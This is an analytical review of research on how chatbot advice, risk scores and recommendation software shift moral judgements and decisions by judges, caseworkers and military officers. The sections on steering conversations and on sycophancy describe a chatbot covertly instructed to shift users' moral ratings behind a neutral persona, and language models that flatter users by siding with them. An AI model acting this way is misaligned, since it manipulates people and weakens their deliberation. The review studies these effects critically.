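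Ikeda also asked people to choose a surgeon. Without advice, 21.6% preferred a man with 20 years of experience to a woman with 30. Advice to choose the man raised that share, while advice to choose the woman barely lowered it, perhaps because most people already preferred her. People who worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to say that advice had changed their answers, and trust in AI made no significant difference. But this analysis relies on people's reports of what they would have chosen without advice, and Krügel and colleagues had given reason to doubt such reports.

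### Whether the arguments matter

Unlike the algorithms of 2022, a chatbot can argue for its advice, so its users may simply be responding to its reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this by removing the arguments from the advice some participants saw. In May 2023 they showed people the footbridge dilemma with one of two answers from the earlier study, either in full or cut down to the recommendation. They analysed responses from 1,269 people who passed the same kind of check. The answers dated from December 2022, but by the time of the experiment ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side.

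| Source and form of the advice | Approved after advice for the push | Approved after advice against | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The study detected no added effect from the arguments, and bare recommendations had a slightly larger effect than recommendations with arguments. With about 160 people in each ChatGPT group, a rough 95% range for the arguments' contribution runs from adding 2 points to subtracting 24. The arguments may have added a little, but they are unlikely to account for most of the advice's effect.

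Krügel and colleagues think that people accept advice because a moral dilemma is unpleasant and any recommendation offers a way out. They think people afterwards justify their choice by the adviser's authority or, if they cannot, by the quality of the argument. Among participants who followed the advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT gave it less moral authority than those who believed it came from a moral adviser (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, when it included an argument), but they found the identical text more plausible (4.31 against 3.79).

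This explanation fits the data, but people may instead have rated the text against what they expected from its source, so that the same paragraph would be more impressive from a chatbot than from an ethicist. The experiment also did not measure how unpleasant people found the dilemma or whether advice relieved them. Some participants might have inferred from the advice which answer the researchers wanted.

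The result is also weaker evidence about arguments in general than the paper's title suggests, because the main arguments in the footbridge dilemma are obvious to anyone who reads it. Five lives are more than one, and pushing a man to his death is terrible. ChatGPT's extra sentences added little to this. In the intensive-care case, by contrast, an adviser could point out that the bed improves the woman's chances more than the man's, which the doctor may not have considered. That argument could well change the doctor's mind where a bare "admit the woman" would not.

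A laboratory study from Moscow, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), reports the opposite result. Its 165 participants responded to 18 trolley-type moral dilemmas. One group answered alone. A second answered on a video call after hearing several people, all secretly working for the researchers, give the same answer. The other two groups heard what they believed was an AI but was actually recordings in a robotic voice. One of these groups heard only the answer, while the other also heard one or two sentences of justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right.

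Venerina and colleagues scored each person by the average distance between their answers and a set of "predicted" answers, so a lower score meant more conformity. The average score was 1.56 in the group with an AI that gave answers without reasons, 1.23 in the group with an AI that gave reasons, and 1.12 in the group with a human majority. The difference between the two AI groups was large and very unlikely to be due to chance, although each group had only about 41 people.

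It is unclear what the score measures. The paper says that the predicted answers came from the group that answered alone. If so, a low score would mean that people answered much as they would have without influence, and the AI that gave reasons would have swayed them less than the one that gave none. The paper is also inconsistent about which kind of answer the script favoured. It describes the scripted answers as deontological (based on duties rather than consequences), but one of its sample justifications supports an option because it "preserves more lives", and it concludes that the AI made people more utilitarian.

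If the researchers are right that reasons increased conformity, both studies could still be correct, because they put people in different situations. Krügel and colleagues gave each person one piece of advice that defended a familiar position. The Moscow participants heard a machine give a dozen answers, which most of them thought were wrong. In interviews, some who had heard only answers without reasons called it a "soulless machine" or decided that its developers had not finished training it. Some who had heard its reasons thought it knew more about morality than they did. Reasons may matter a good deal when a recommendation is strange, but little when it is already respectable. The researchers could check this by analysing only the first few dilemmas, before people had time to form an opinion of the machine.

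The study by Krügel and colleagues is much stronger than the other because it had more participants and a clear outcome. It is good evidence that a single recommendation can sway people without an argument. Neither study compared a good argument with a bad one, so the evidence does not show whether people can tell them apart in moral advice.

### Conversations that steer

In all of these experiments people read or heard fixed advice, whereas a chatbot can respond to what they say. In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Teng and colleagues had a chatbot shift 53 people's ratings of immoral acts. Participants spoke to it for five minutes about each of four acts, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler because the pupil fell asleep.

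A chatbot that helps people by asking questions may not be neutral. This chatbot's instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" but told it to persuade users through questions and comparisons, without ever revealing which way it was steering them or asking them to change a rating. To users, it would have looked much like the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed.

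Teng and colleagues stress that the changes lasted and even grew over two weeks, but it is safer to conclude only that they lasted, which is striking after a five-minute conversation. The average ratings moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, but these differences could easily be due to chance. In the comparison condition, ratings of acts that people had first rated above five also drifted down over the same two weeks.

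Views on punishment changed much less. Overall, they shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction immediately after the conversations, but this shift had disappeared two weeks later. Among people whom the chatbot had pushed towards stricter judgements, however, the average punishment rating rose from 3.2 before the conversation to 4.3 at the follow-up, while those pushed towards leniency showed no significant change. People can evidently come to see an act as less wrong without wanting to punish it less. The instructions targeted only the ratings of immorality, so a chatbot told to argue about punishment might have changed these views more.

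The comparison conversations were about subjects such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. They show that chatting with a machine does not by itself shift the ratings, but they do not show how much five minutes of honest discussion of the same act would have shifted them. No group talked to a human persuader. Teng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's influence may last longer than other people's, because an earlier study found that conformity to a group fades within about three days. That study used a different method, so the two results are hard to compare.

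### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot can influence a moral judgement without being instructed to persuade, and agreeing with the user may be enough. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and approve of their actions. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

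Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such approval affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read an AI response that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the endorsement rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and 1.45 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

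In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People who talked to the flattering version felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends. Adjusting for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed these results. In both experiments, people rated the flattering chatbot's responses as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

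The first experiment is unusual in this literature because it has something like a correct answer. The forum's readers agreed that the writer was at fault, so advice that makes people feel they were right moves them away from a consensus, though Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably an American one. The second experiment has no such standard because nobody heard the other side of the conflicts. Some participants may have been right to feel wronged, in which case apologising would have been foolish.

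Both experiments also lack a group that used no chatbot, so the gap between the two versions could mean that flattery made people more self-righteous, that the other version made them more self-critical, or both. An exploratory analysis found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain the difference. If so, the chatbot distorted deliberation mainly by leaving things out, which is hard for a user to notice because nothing on the screen is false.

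### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

In most of these studies, participants neither gain nor lose anything by their answers. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, gave 1,817 participants a financial reason to lie. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning from 50 pence for a report of 1 to £3 for a report of 6. The researchers could not see the rolls, so they could not tell whether any individual had lied. But honest reports average 3.5 over a large group, so an average well above that reveals dishonesty.

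Before rolling, most participants read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying, while one group read none. Some of the advice came from other participants and the rest from GPT-J, an openly available language model that the researchers had adapted using the human texts. The researchers told only some readers whether a person or the model had written the advice.

In an experiment by Leib and colleagues, advice to lie made people more dishonest, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. Human and AI advice had the same effect, whether or not people were told the source. The researchers had screened the texts for coherence and clarity and kept only 20 of each kind, so the AI texts were better than the model's typical output, though current models would hardly need this screening.

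The asymmetry is probably the most useful result. Someone who always reports a 6 earns £3 instead of an average of £1.75, so advice to lie encourages people to do what already earns them more. Leib and colleagues suggest that such advice also lets people break a rule without feeling worse about themselves. Following advice to be honest means giving up money for a principle people already know. In Ikeda's switch dilemma, where nobody had anything to gain, advice worked in both directions. An adviser that is equally good at arguing for and against temptation may therefore still do more harm than good. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) examines whether other people punish selfish behaviour less when it was advised.

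However, participants had little to gain by lying, about 12 pence on average, because only one in ten received the money from the die roll. When a lie is serious, people might resist advice to tell it, or they might welcome the advice even more as an excuse.

### When a system improves moral judgement

Fewer experiments have looked for benefits, but some have found them. In Ebrahimi and Hassanein's study, demographic details helped users recognise a moral issue. Providing these details is easier to defend than giving a recommendation, because they only showed users something that was already relevant. But recognising the issue is only the first step of an ethical decision, and someone who notices that a decision affects elderly patients can still treat them badly. The same details could also mislead a doctor who sees a patient's age or ethnicity on the screen and gives it weight when she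 should not.

The experiments on flattery can also be read as evidence of how chatbots could help. Users were more willing to repair a relationship after talking to a chatbot that did not simply side with them than after talking to one that did. The less flattering chatbot also drew attention to the other person more often. Teng and colleagues mention research in which tailored conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories long term. Many moral disagreements depend partly on facts, so a system that corrects false beliefs could improve moral judgements without giving moral advice.

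Disagreement can be useful as well. In *Anger Speaks Louder?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that always argued against the user's first choice, hoping that opposition would make people less rigid. The 147 people who completed the study judged dilemmas such as whether to pay a ransom that would fund further violence. They answered, rated their certainty, read the assistant's objection and then answered again. The objections were all worded unemotionally, but some people saw them in an animated speech bubble that expressed anger or sadness.

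The angry bubbles shifted people's certainty significantly towards the opposite choice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a shift may be a sign of open-mindedness, since people who are less sure tend to examine information more carefully. But the anger, which came from a cartoon, gave people no reason to change their minds. At most it signalled that someone might find the choice outrageous. A doctor who becomes less certain because a speech bubble shakes has learned nothing about either patient. To show a benefit, researchers would need to find that people then considered the objection more carefully, not only that they felt less sure.

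### From hypothetical dilemmas to real conduct

These experiments measured different steps of an ethical decision. Ebrahimi and Hassanein measured awareness, the trolley studies measured judgements of what is right, and Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do. Only Leib and colleagues measured what people did. An effect on one step may not carry over to the next. A person may decide that pushing the stranger is right but be unable to do it, or feel no need to apologise but do so anyway when she next sees her friend.

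Leib and colleagues cite studies in which people who lied in the die-rolling task were also more likely to travel without a ticket or miss work without a reason. These are correlations, but they give some support to the task as a measure of petty dishonesty, which is roughly what it is meant to capture. None of the trolley experiments described here checked whether participants' answers matched their behaviour elsewhere.

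The main question for research on advice is whether advice that changes survey answers would also change conduct, and by how much. For this purpose, it may not matter much whether someone's answer to the footbridge dilemma predicts what she would do on a real bridge. There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect on conduct. Survey participants who earn $1.25 for five minutes of their time have little reason to resist a suggestion, and many of them have no settled view about trolleys. A doctor, by contrast, has training, colleagues and hospital rules, and she will have to face the family of the patient she turns away.

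But the effect could also be larger in real decisions. Krügel and colleagues believe that people take advice to escape the burden of a dilemma, and if they are right, advice should be more tempting when the burden is real. Also, unlike a trolley problem, a survival estimate on a hospital screen is not obviously a moral problem.

An audience also affects people's answers. In the Moscow study, people who had answered aloud after a unanimous group wrote down a different answer in private 56% of the time. Among those who had answered after the AI, whether or not it gave reasons, fewer than 3% of private answers differed from the public ones. This suggests that people give in to a group partly to avoid disapproval, and that they more often mean it when they agree with a machine. If so, experiments in which people answer alone on a screen would understate pressure from colleagues but might capture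 a chatbot's influence fairly well.

The kidney scenario in the 2022 experiments is the closest of these cases to the last intensive-care bed. When people did not know what the algorithm was based on, its advice made little difference to whether they put a friend or a stranger on the waiting list, although it swayed the recruiters and the prosecutors. People may be more careful when a life depends on their decision. But only about 50 people read each recommendation, so the difference could also be due to chance, and the algorithm modelled on impartial people did influence decisions across the same three scenarios.

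## How risk scores and recommendations change professional decisions

Judges, child-welfare workers and soldiers use advice from software in real decisions, and researchers can study records of some of those decisions. Much of the advice is about facts. For example, a risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and the judge decides what to do about it. Officials who adopt these tools tend to assume that a better estimate improves the decision without changing how the judge weighs public safety against the defendant's liberty.

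### How an estimate can change a value judgement

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to keep a defendant in jail until trial. She might release someone who then commits a crime, or detain someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Set the harm of a wrongful detention at 1 and the harm of a wrongful release at *R*. If the probability of a crime is *p*, the expected harm of releasing the defendant is *pR* and the expected harm of detaining him is 1 − *p*. Detention does less expected harm when *pR* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as:

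*p* > 1/(1 + *R*)

The risk at which a judge starts to detain people therefore reveals how she weighs the two mistakes.

| She detains when the risk exceeds | She treats a wrongful release as |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | equally harmful (*R* = 1) |
| 1/3 | twice as harmful (*R* = 2) |
| 1/5 | four times as harmful (*R* = 4) |
| 1/10 | nine times as harmful (*R* = 9) |

Now suppose the court starts showing her a risk percentage for each defendant, and over some months her threshold drifts from one half to one third, even though every percentage is accurate. *R* has doubled, although nobody has argued that wrongful releases are worse than she used to think. She used to release defendants with a 40% risk. She now detains all of them, including the 60 or so in every 100 who would not have committed a crime.

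The exact doubling depends on treating detention as harmless when the defendant would have offended. If detention harms everyone detained, the threshold is the harm of a detention divided by the harm of a crime. When the threshold falls from one half to one third, the judge goes from counting a crime as twice as bad as a detention to counting it as three times as bad, an increase of half. Under either assumption, she has become more willing to jail people to prevent crime.

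Court records alone cannot show whether risk scores have changed a judge's threshold for detention. A judge who detains more people after seeing scores may have lowered her threshold, or she may have learned that the defendants are riskier than she thought.

### Risk scores in an experiment

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate these two explanations. The 2,140 participants were members of the public, not officials. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest applications for government home-improvement loans, which are meant partly to help people on low incomes.

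In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and some did not. Some made yes-or-no decisions, while others only predicted the risk. Green and Chen used the average prediction about each defendant or applicant to estimate the risk that the decision-makers perceived. They gave the two tasks to different people because asking the decision-makers about risk would have drawn their attention to it.

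In the loan setting, the score made participants' predictions more accurate and lowered their average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Lower estimates should have led to fewer rejections, but the rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 18.8% when participants had the score and 8.7% when they did not.

Green and Chen fitted a model to these decisions that implies a threshold, the perceived risk at which the average participant would be equally likely to approve or reject an applicant. The threshold was about 69% without the score and about 52% with it. *R*, here the harm of a bad loan relative to the harm of refusing a good one, doubled from about 0.45 to about 0.9. Almost all the applicants looked safer than 52%, so both thresholds are extrapolations. But in the model, the odds of rejection were roughly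 twice as high with the score at any given level of risk, and that estimate does not depend on the extrapolation.

The threshold hardly changed in the pretrial setting, where it was about 46% without the score and 45% with it. But participants who saw the score reacted more strongly to differences in risk. They were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and 8.7 points more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60%. In simulations, this change reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them by 1.9 points.

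Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

However, the loan result depends on the assumption that the people making decisions perceived the same risks as the people making predictions. Those making predictions had good reason to stay close to the score, because they earned a bonus for accuracy and gave their answers as percentages, just as the score did. The decision-makers had less reason to. If they had ignored the score completely, rejections would have stayed at about 22% while predictions fell, and the analysis would have counted this as greater caution. Their decisions did shift somewhat in line with the predictions, so they did not ignore the score completely, but some of the apparent change in values could be due to people paying it little attention.

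The pretrial result may also have arisen because the shared score brought participants' private estimates of risk closer together. Their decisions would then follow the average estimate more closely even if nobody weighed risk differently.

Green and Chen also describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. However, the researchers recorded only the sentences, so the assessment may have changed what the judges believed about the defendants rather than how much they cared about risk.

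### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

The best evidence from a working court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judicial officer decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A second formula combines these scores with local policy, including how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The recommendation therefore already includes someone's view about *R*.

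From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff gave the judge the assessment only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases and found little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

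| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| It was for cash, and the judge asked for a signature | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| It was for a signature, and the judge asked for cash | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge asked for cash, in all | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, so a judge who had adopted its assessment of risk should have required cash more often. But the overall rate, shown in the last row, hardly changed. The judge seems to have changed which defendants had to pay while remaining about as severe as before, which is what a defender of risk scores would hope for.

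The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

"Worse" here means a higher simple error rate, which counts both kinds of mistake equally and so assumes that *R* is 1. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a county considers new crimes and missed court dates serious enough. A county that did might prefer the formula to the judge. Comparing the accuracy of a person and a machine can therefore depend on the value judgement that the machine was supposed to leave to the person.

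The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), show a somewhat clearer effect on decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the assessment was available, and cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. The trial found no significant difference in new crimes (28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it), missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

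Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate risky from safe defendants very well in this county, and only about 5% of the people arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision. They conclude that the assessment did no harm. That seems slightly too generous, since more of the high-scoring defendants had to find money for bail without a measurable gain in public safety.

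### Kentucky adds a recommendation

The Wisconsin trial tested scores and recommendations together. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates the effect of a recommendation alone, using a Kentucky law of June 2011. Judges there already had access to defendants' risk levels when the law added a recommendation against money bail for anyone with a low or moderate risk of missing court or being rearrested. The law added no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

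*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist that determined the risk level. A defendant scored 7 points for having another case pending, and 2 each for lacking a verified local address, a previous failure to appear in court, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. A defendant with all four scored 13, the highest moderate score, and one more point for having no verified means of support made the defendant high risk. Judges heard only the level, usually in a phone call lasting a few minutes. After June 2011, that one point therefore also determined whether they heard a recommendation to be lenient.

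Before the law took effect, judges waived money bail in 32% of cases, although 90% of cases had low or moderate scores. Albright calculates that a recommendation designed to match the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, rather than below 14. The checklist works with either cut-off, and the legislature chose 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

Lenient decisions rose by about 50% among the low- and moderate-risk cases. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases and attributes a rise of 30–40% in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, even though judges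 could easily see without a checklist that these people were low risk.

The checklist had not changed, so the judges had little reason to change their predictions. Albright thinks the recommendation changed their incentives, because a judge who follows it can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. In a simplified version of Albright's model, where money bail always leads to jail, a judge demands money bail when the risk exceeds a threshold, which equals her own loss from jailing someone divided by her own loss from a visible mistake. If the recommendation halves her loss from a mistake, the threshold doubles, say from 20% to 40%.

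Other explanations also fit the results. Judges may have complied out of respect for the legislature's authority, which would be obedience rather than reliance. Or they may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for departing from the recommendation, though "flight risk" was a sufficient reason. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with the explanation about blame.

It is hard to tell whether the recommendation distorted the judges' decisions. As McKay points out, people can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have committed one. Judges may therefore have been harsher than their considered values supported, and the recommendation may have freed them to act on those values. The legislature also changed the threshold deliberately, by passing a law that its opponents could read and argue against. Nobody has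 that chance when a judge's threshold gradually shifts because of a percentage on the screen.

### Professionals who set advice aside

Some professionals barely respond to advice. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a tool that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend. Judges called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing", and overwhelmingly ignored it. Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool. The state's sentencing commission also found in an initial analysis that the tool had not affected sentences.

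Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain the judges' indifference to the tool. After years of protest, the commission had removed its most controversial parts, including the risk score that judges would have seen. The remaining version displayed a small box that read "Additional Information" if the person was rated low or high risk, as a prompt to order a report on their background. Counties had different customs about ordering such reports, and many judges had heard little about the tool. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview. A more important limit is that the tool only prompted judges to order a report, so their indifference does not show how they would treat a plain recommendation to imprison someone.

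*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at resistance, using transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. For some reports, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The caseworkers were instructed to discuss each report before looking at the score.

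When a score matched the team's view, the caseworkers welcomed it and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question it. Scores near the middle frustrated people ("That's a very neutral number for me"). When a score contradicted the team's view, the caseworkers explained why it was probably wrong, saying for instance that it gave too much weight to old reports or could not account for a recent divorce. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, and only two cases where a score changed the outcome. In both, the team had planned to close the case but investigated after seeing a high score.

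Some of the caseworkers' explanations were good, since the tool used no information from the new report. But people who look for faults only in scores they dislike are not checking advice very well, and several caseworkers admitted that they did not know what the scores meant or what data the tool used. The transcripts show that the caseworkers were independent of the software, but do not prove that they deliberated carefully.

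The caseworkers also did not make the central value judgement, which is how high the risk must be to justify an investigation. A team that investigates at a risk of 5% treats a missed case as at least 19 times as harmful as a needless investigation. That may well be right, because an investigation is far less severe than jail. The screen displayed the percentage behind each score, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20, but Eiermann and colleagues saw no team use these percentages to set a threshold. The caseworkers discussed only the score out of 20, and a 20 probably sounds more alarming than a 35% chance.

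*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff at a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow the software when it displayed a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could not see the correct score, so they must have relied on something else they knew about the family. This is evidence that professionals can tell good advice from bad, and it comes close to what researchers call appropriate reliance. However, the errors came from a technical fault, and staff may be worse at catching errors they share with the software, such as treating poverty as neglect.

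Pruss describes another study of child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania, in which call screeners' decisions produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than the algorithm alone would have. The screeners looked at each case as a whole and adjusted for what they knew the algorithm missed.

Discretion can also widen such gaps. Pruss reports earlier research finding that Kentucky judges set aside lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants, and that Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But Virginia's judges also departed from recommendations that would have lengthened young people's sentences. Professionals who override a score draw on their knowledge and any prejudices they have, so it is hard to say in general whether more overriding would be good.

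### Choosing whom to strike

Military software can search phone records, drone video and intelligence reports to produce a list of people or buildings to attack. It may also suggest a weapon and estimate how many civilians would die. The list frames the decision as whether to strike each target. Waiting another day or trying to capture someone may be better, but the commander has to think of those options unprompted.

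Setting the cut-off for the list requires the same sort of value judgement as setting a judge's threshold. If a system lists everyone who is more likely than not to be a combatant, and officers strike everyone listed, they are treating killing a civilian as no worse than sparing a combatant. With a cut-off of 90%, they would be treating killing a civilian as nine times worse.

Militaries have publicly described some uses of these systems. In 2023 the Israeli military described on its website a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", that uses automated tools to produce targets quickly. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore said that people checked what the software found. She also said that in exercises, a system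 that recommended weapons and the order of attack had often done worse than humans.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the number depended on how broadly commanders defined a militant. They also said the army used the system despite knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

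If the officers' account is accurate, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people (10% of 37,000). That figure does not show how many deaths were due to reliance on software. The same officers said that commanders had permitted far more civilian deaths per strike than in earlier wars. That policy could have killed many people even if every target had been identified correctly.

The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that decision support can help commanders protect civilians by gathering and analysing information faster, but insists that it should support human judgement, not replace it, in decisions about life and death. Lewis and Ilachinski are more hopeful in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a report for the American research organisation CNA. They argue that many civilians die because soldiers mistake them for combatants or fail to notice them near a target,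 and that software could help prevent both errors.

These positions are compatible, and much of the disagreement is about whether armies will use the time that software saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. If a system halved civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had people play the operator of an armed drone in a simulation. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them as an enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their minds. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, but not that its advice was random. When the robot disagreed, participants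 reversed their decisions in most cases, and their performance became substantially worse.

Random advice does so much damage because someone who is usually right will mostly reverse correct decisions when she follows it. Suppose she is right 70% of the time, the robot disagrees at random half the time, and she gives in to two-thirds of its objections. She ends up right only about 57% of the time.

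This is good evidence that advice can change a simulated decision to kill, but weaker evidence about moral judgement. The participants had to remember a symbol they had barely seen, and someone unsure what she saw may sensibly defer to a robot she assumes had a better view. Nobody asked them whether a strike was worth the risk to civilians. They were not trained soldiers, and they had no other intelligence to consult. They had much less to weigh against the advice than a caseworker who has just spent ten minutes discussing a family.

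### When professionals defer and when they resist

In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on criminal justice and concludes that risk scores and recommendations have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky is the obvious exception, perhaps largely because its recommendation protected judges who followed it.

Other evidence suggests that professionals defer more readily when deferring is safe for them. Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) describes a study by Esthappan in which judges often deferred to risk scores when they thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety, and saw little risk to their own reputations in those cases. In Colorado, both decisions that changed moved towards an investigation, which is the safer choice for a caseworker who fears missing a case of abuse.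 One team also worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision to close a case "because of the score". If this pattern is general, advice will influence professionals most when it favours the choice they are least likely to be blamed for, which may not be the best one for the defendant or the child.

Professionals have a reason to resist a score when they have information the software lacks, as the hotline staff did. When they get that information may also matter. The Colorado caseworkers had already reached a view when they saw the score, while a Kentucky judge heard the risk level and the facts of the case in the same short call. This difference in order plausibly explains part of the difference in their responses, but no study has compared the two arrangements with the same professionals and the same tool. Lack of time probably makes people more likely to follow a score. Some of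 the judges in Esthappan's study said they used scores for efficiency, in hearings that often took less than five minutes.

The form of the advice matters too. A score of 12 out of 20 is little help to a caseworker who has to choose between opening and closing a case, and a box that read "Additional Information" was even less help to Pennsylvania's judges. A recommendation is easier to act on because it turns the estimate into a choice, but it does so using a threshold that someone else has set.

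Judges' deference to risk scores can fade. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Release without a cash payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Whether a study finds that risk scores change judges' decisions can therefore depend on when it measures them.

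## Whether reliance weakens deliberation and moral skill

Some philosophers worry that people who take advice from decision support systems for years become worse at deciding without it. This is called moral deskilling. Green, the director of technology ethics at the Markkula Center, attributes it to a lack of experience and practice, and credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor and her 2015 paper *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*. Vallor thinks technology could also improve moral skill, though she doubts that current market and cultural forces favour this.

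Deskilling is different from over-reliance. A doctor might follow a bad recommendation and still be able to decide alone, or she might lose skill over years of following good ones.

### Vallor's argument

The argument for moral deskilling has three premises:

1. People acquire and keep moral skill by making moral decisions repeatedly.
2. Taking advice replaces some of that practice.
3. People's other moral practice does not make up for the loss.

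If all three are true, people who rely on advice will end up less skilled than they would otherwise have been, even if they don't get worse. A junior doctor could improve every year and still be less skilled than she would have been without the system.

The first premise comes from virtue ethics, which treats morality as a matter of good character. Poszler and Lange quote Vallor's example of honesty, which people can acquire only through "repeated practice of truth-telling". With enough practice, they develop practical wisdom, which lets them adapt quickly to what each situation demands. The second premise is easiest to see where software proposes an action and a person only approves or vetoes it. Vallor argues that people in this role practise a narrow set of supervisory skills and eventually cannot make qualified moral judgements on their own.

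### Practice without a score

Practice improves a skill mainly when people find out how well they did. A tennis player can see that a shot landed out. A doctor who gives the last bed to one of two patients learns whether that patient survives, but not whether the choice was right or what would have happened to the other patient in that bed. After ten years of such decisions, the doctor may be wiser, or may just be faster and more confident while making the same mistakes.

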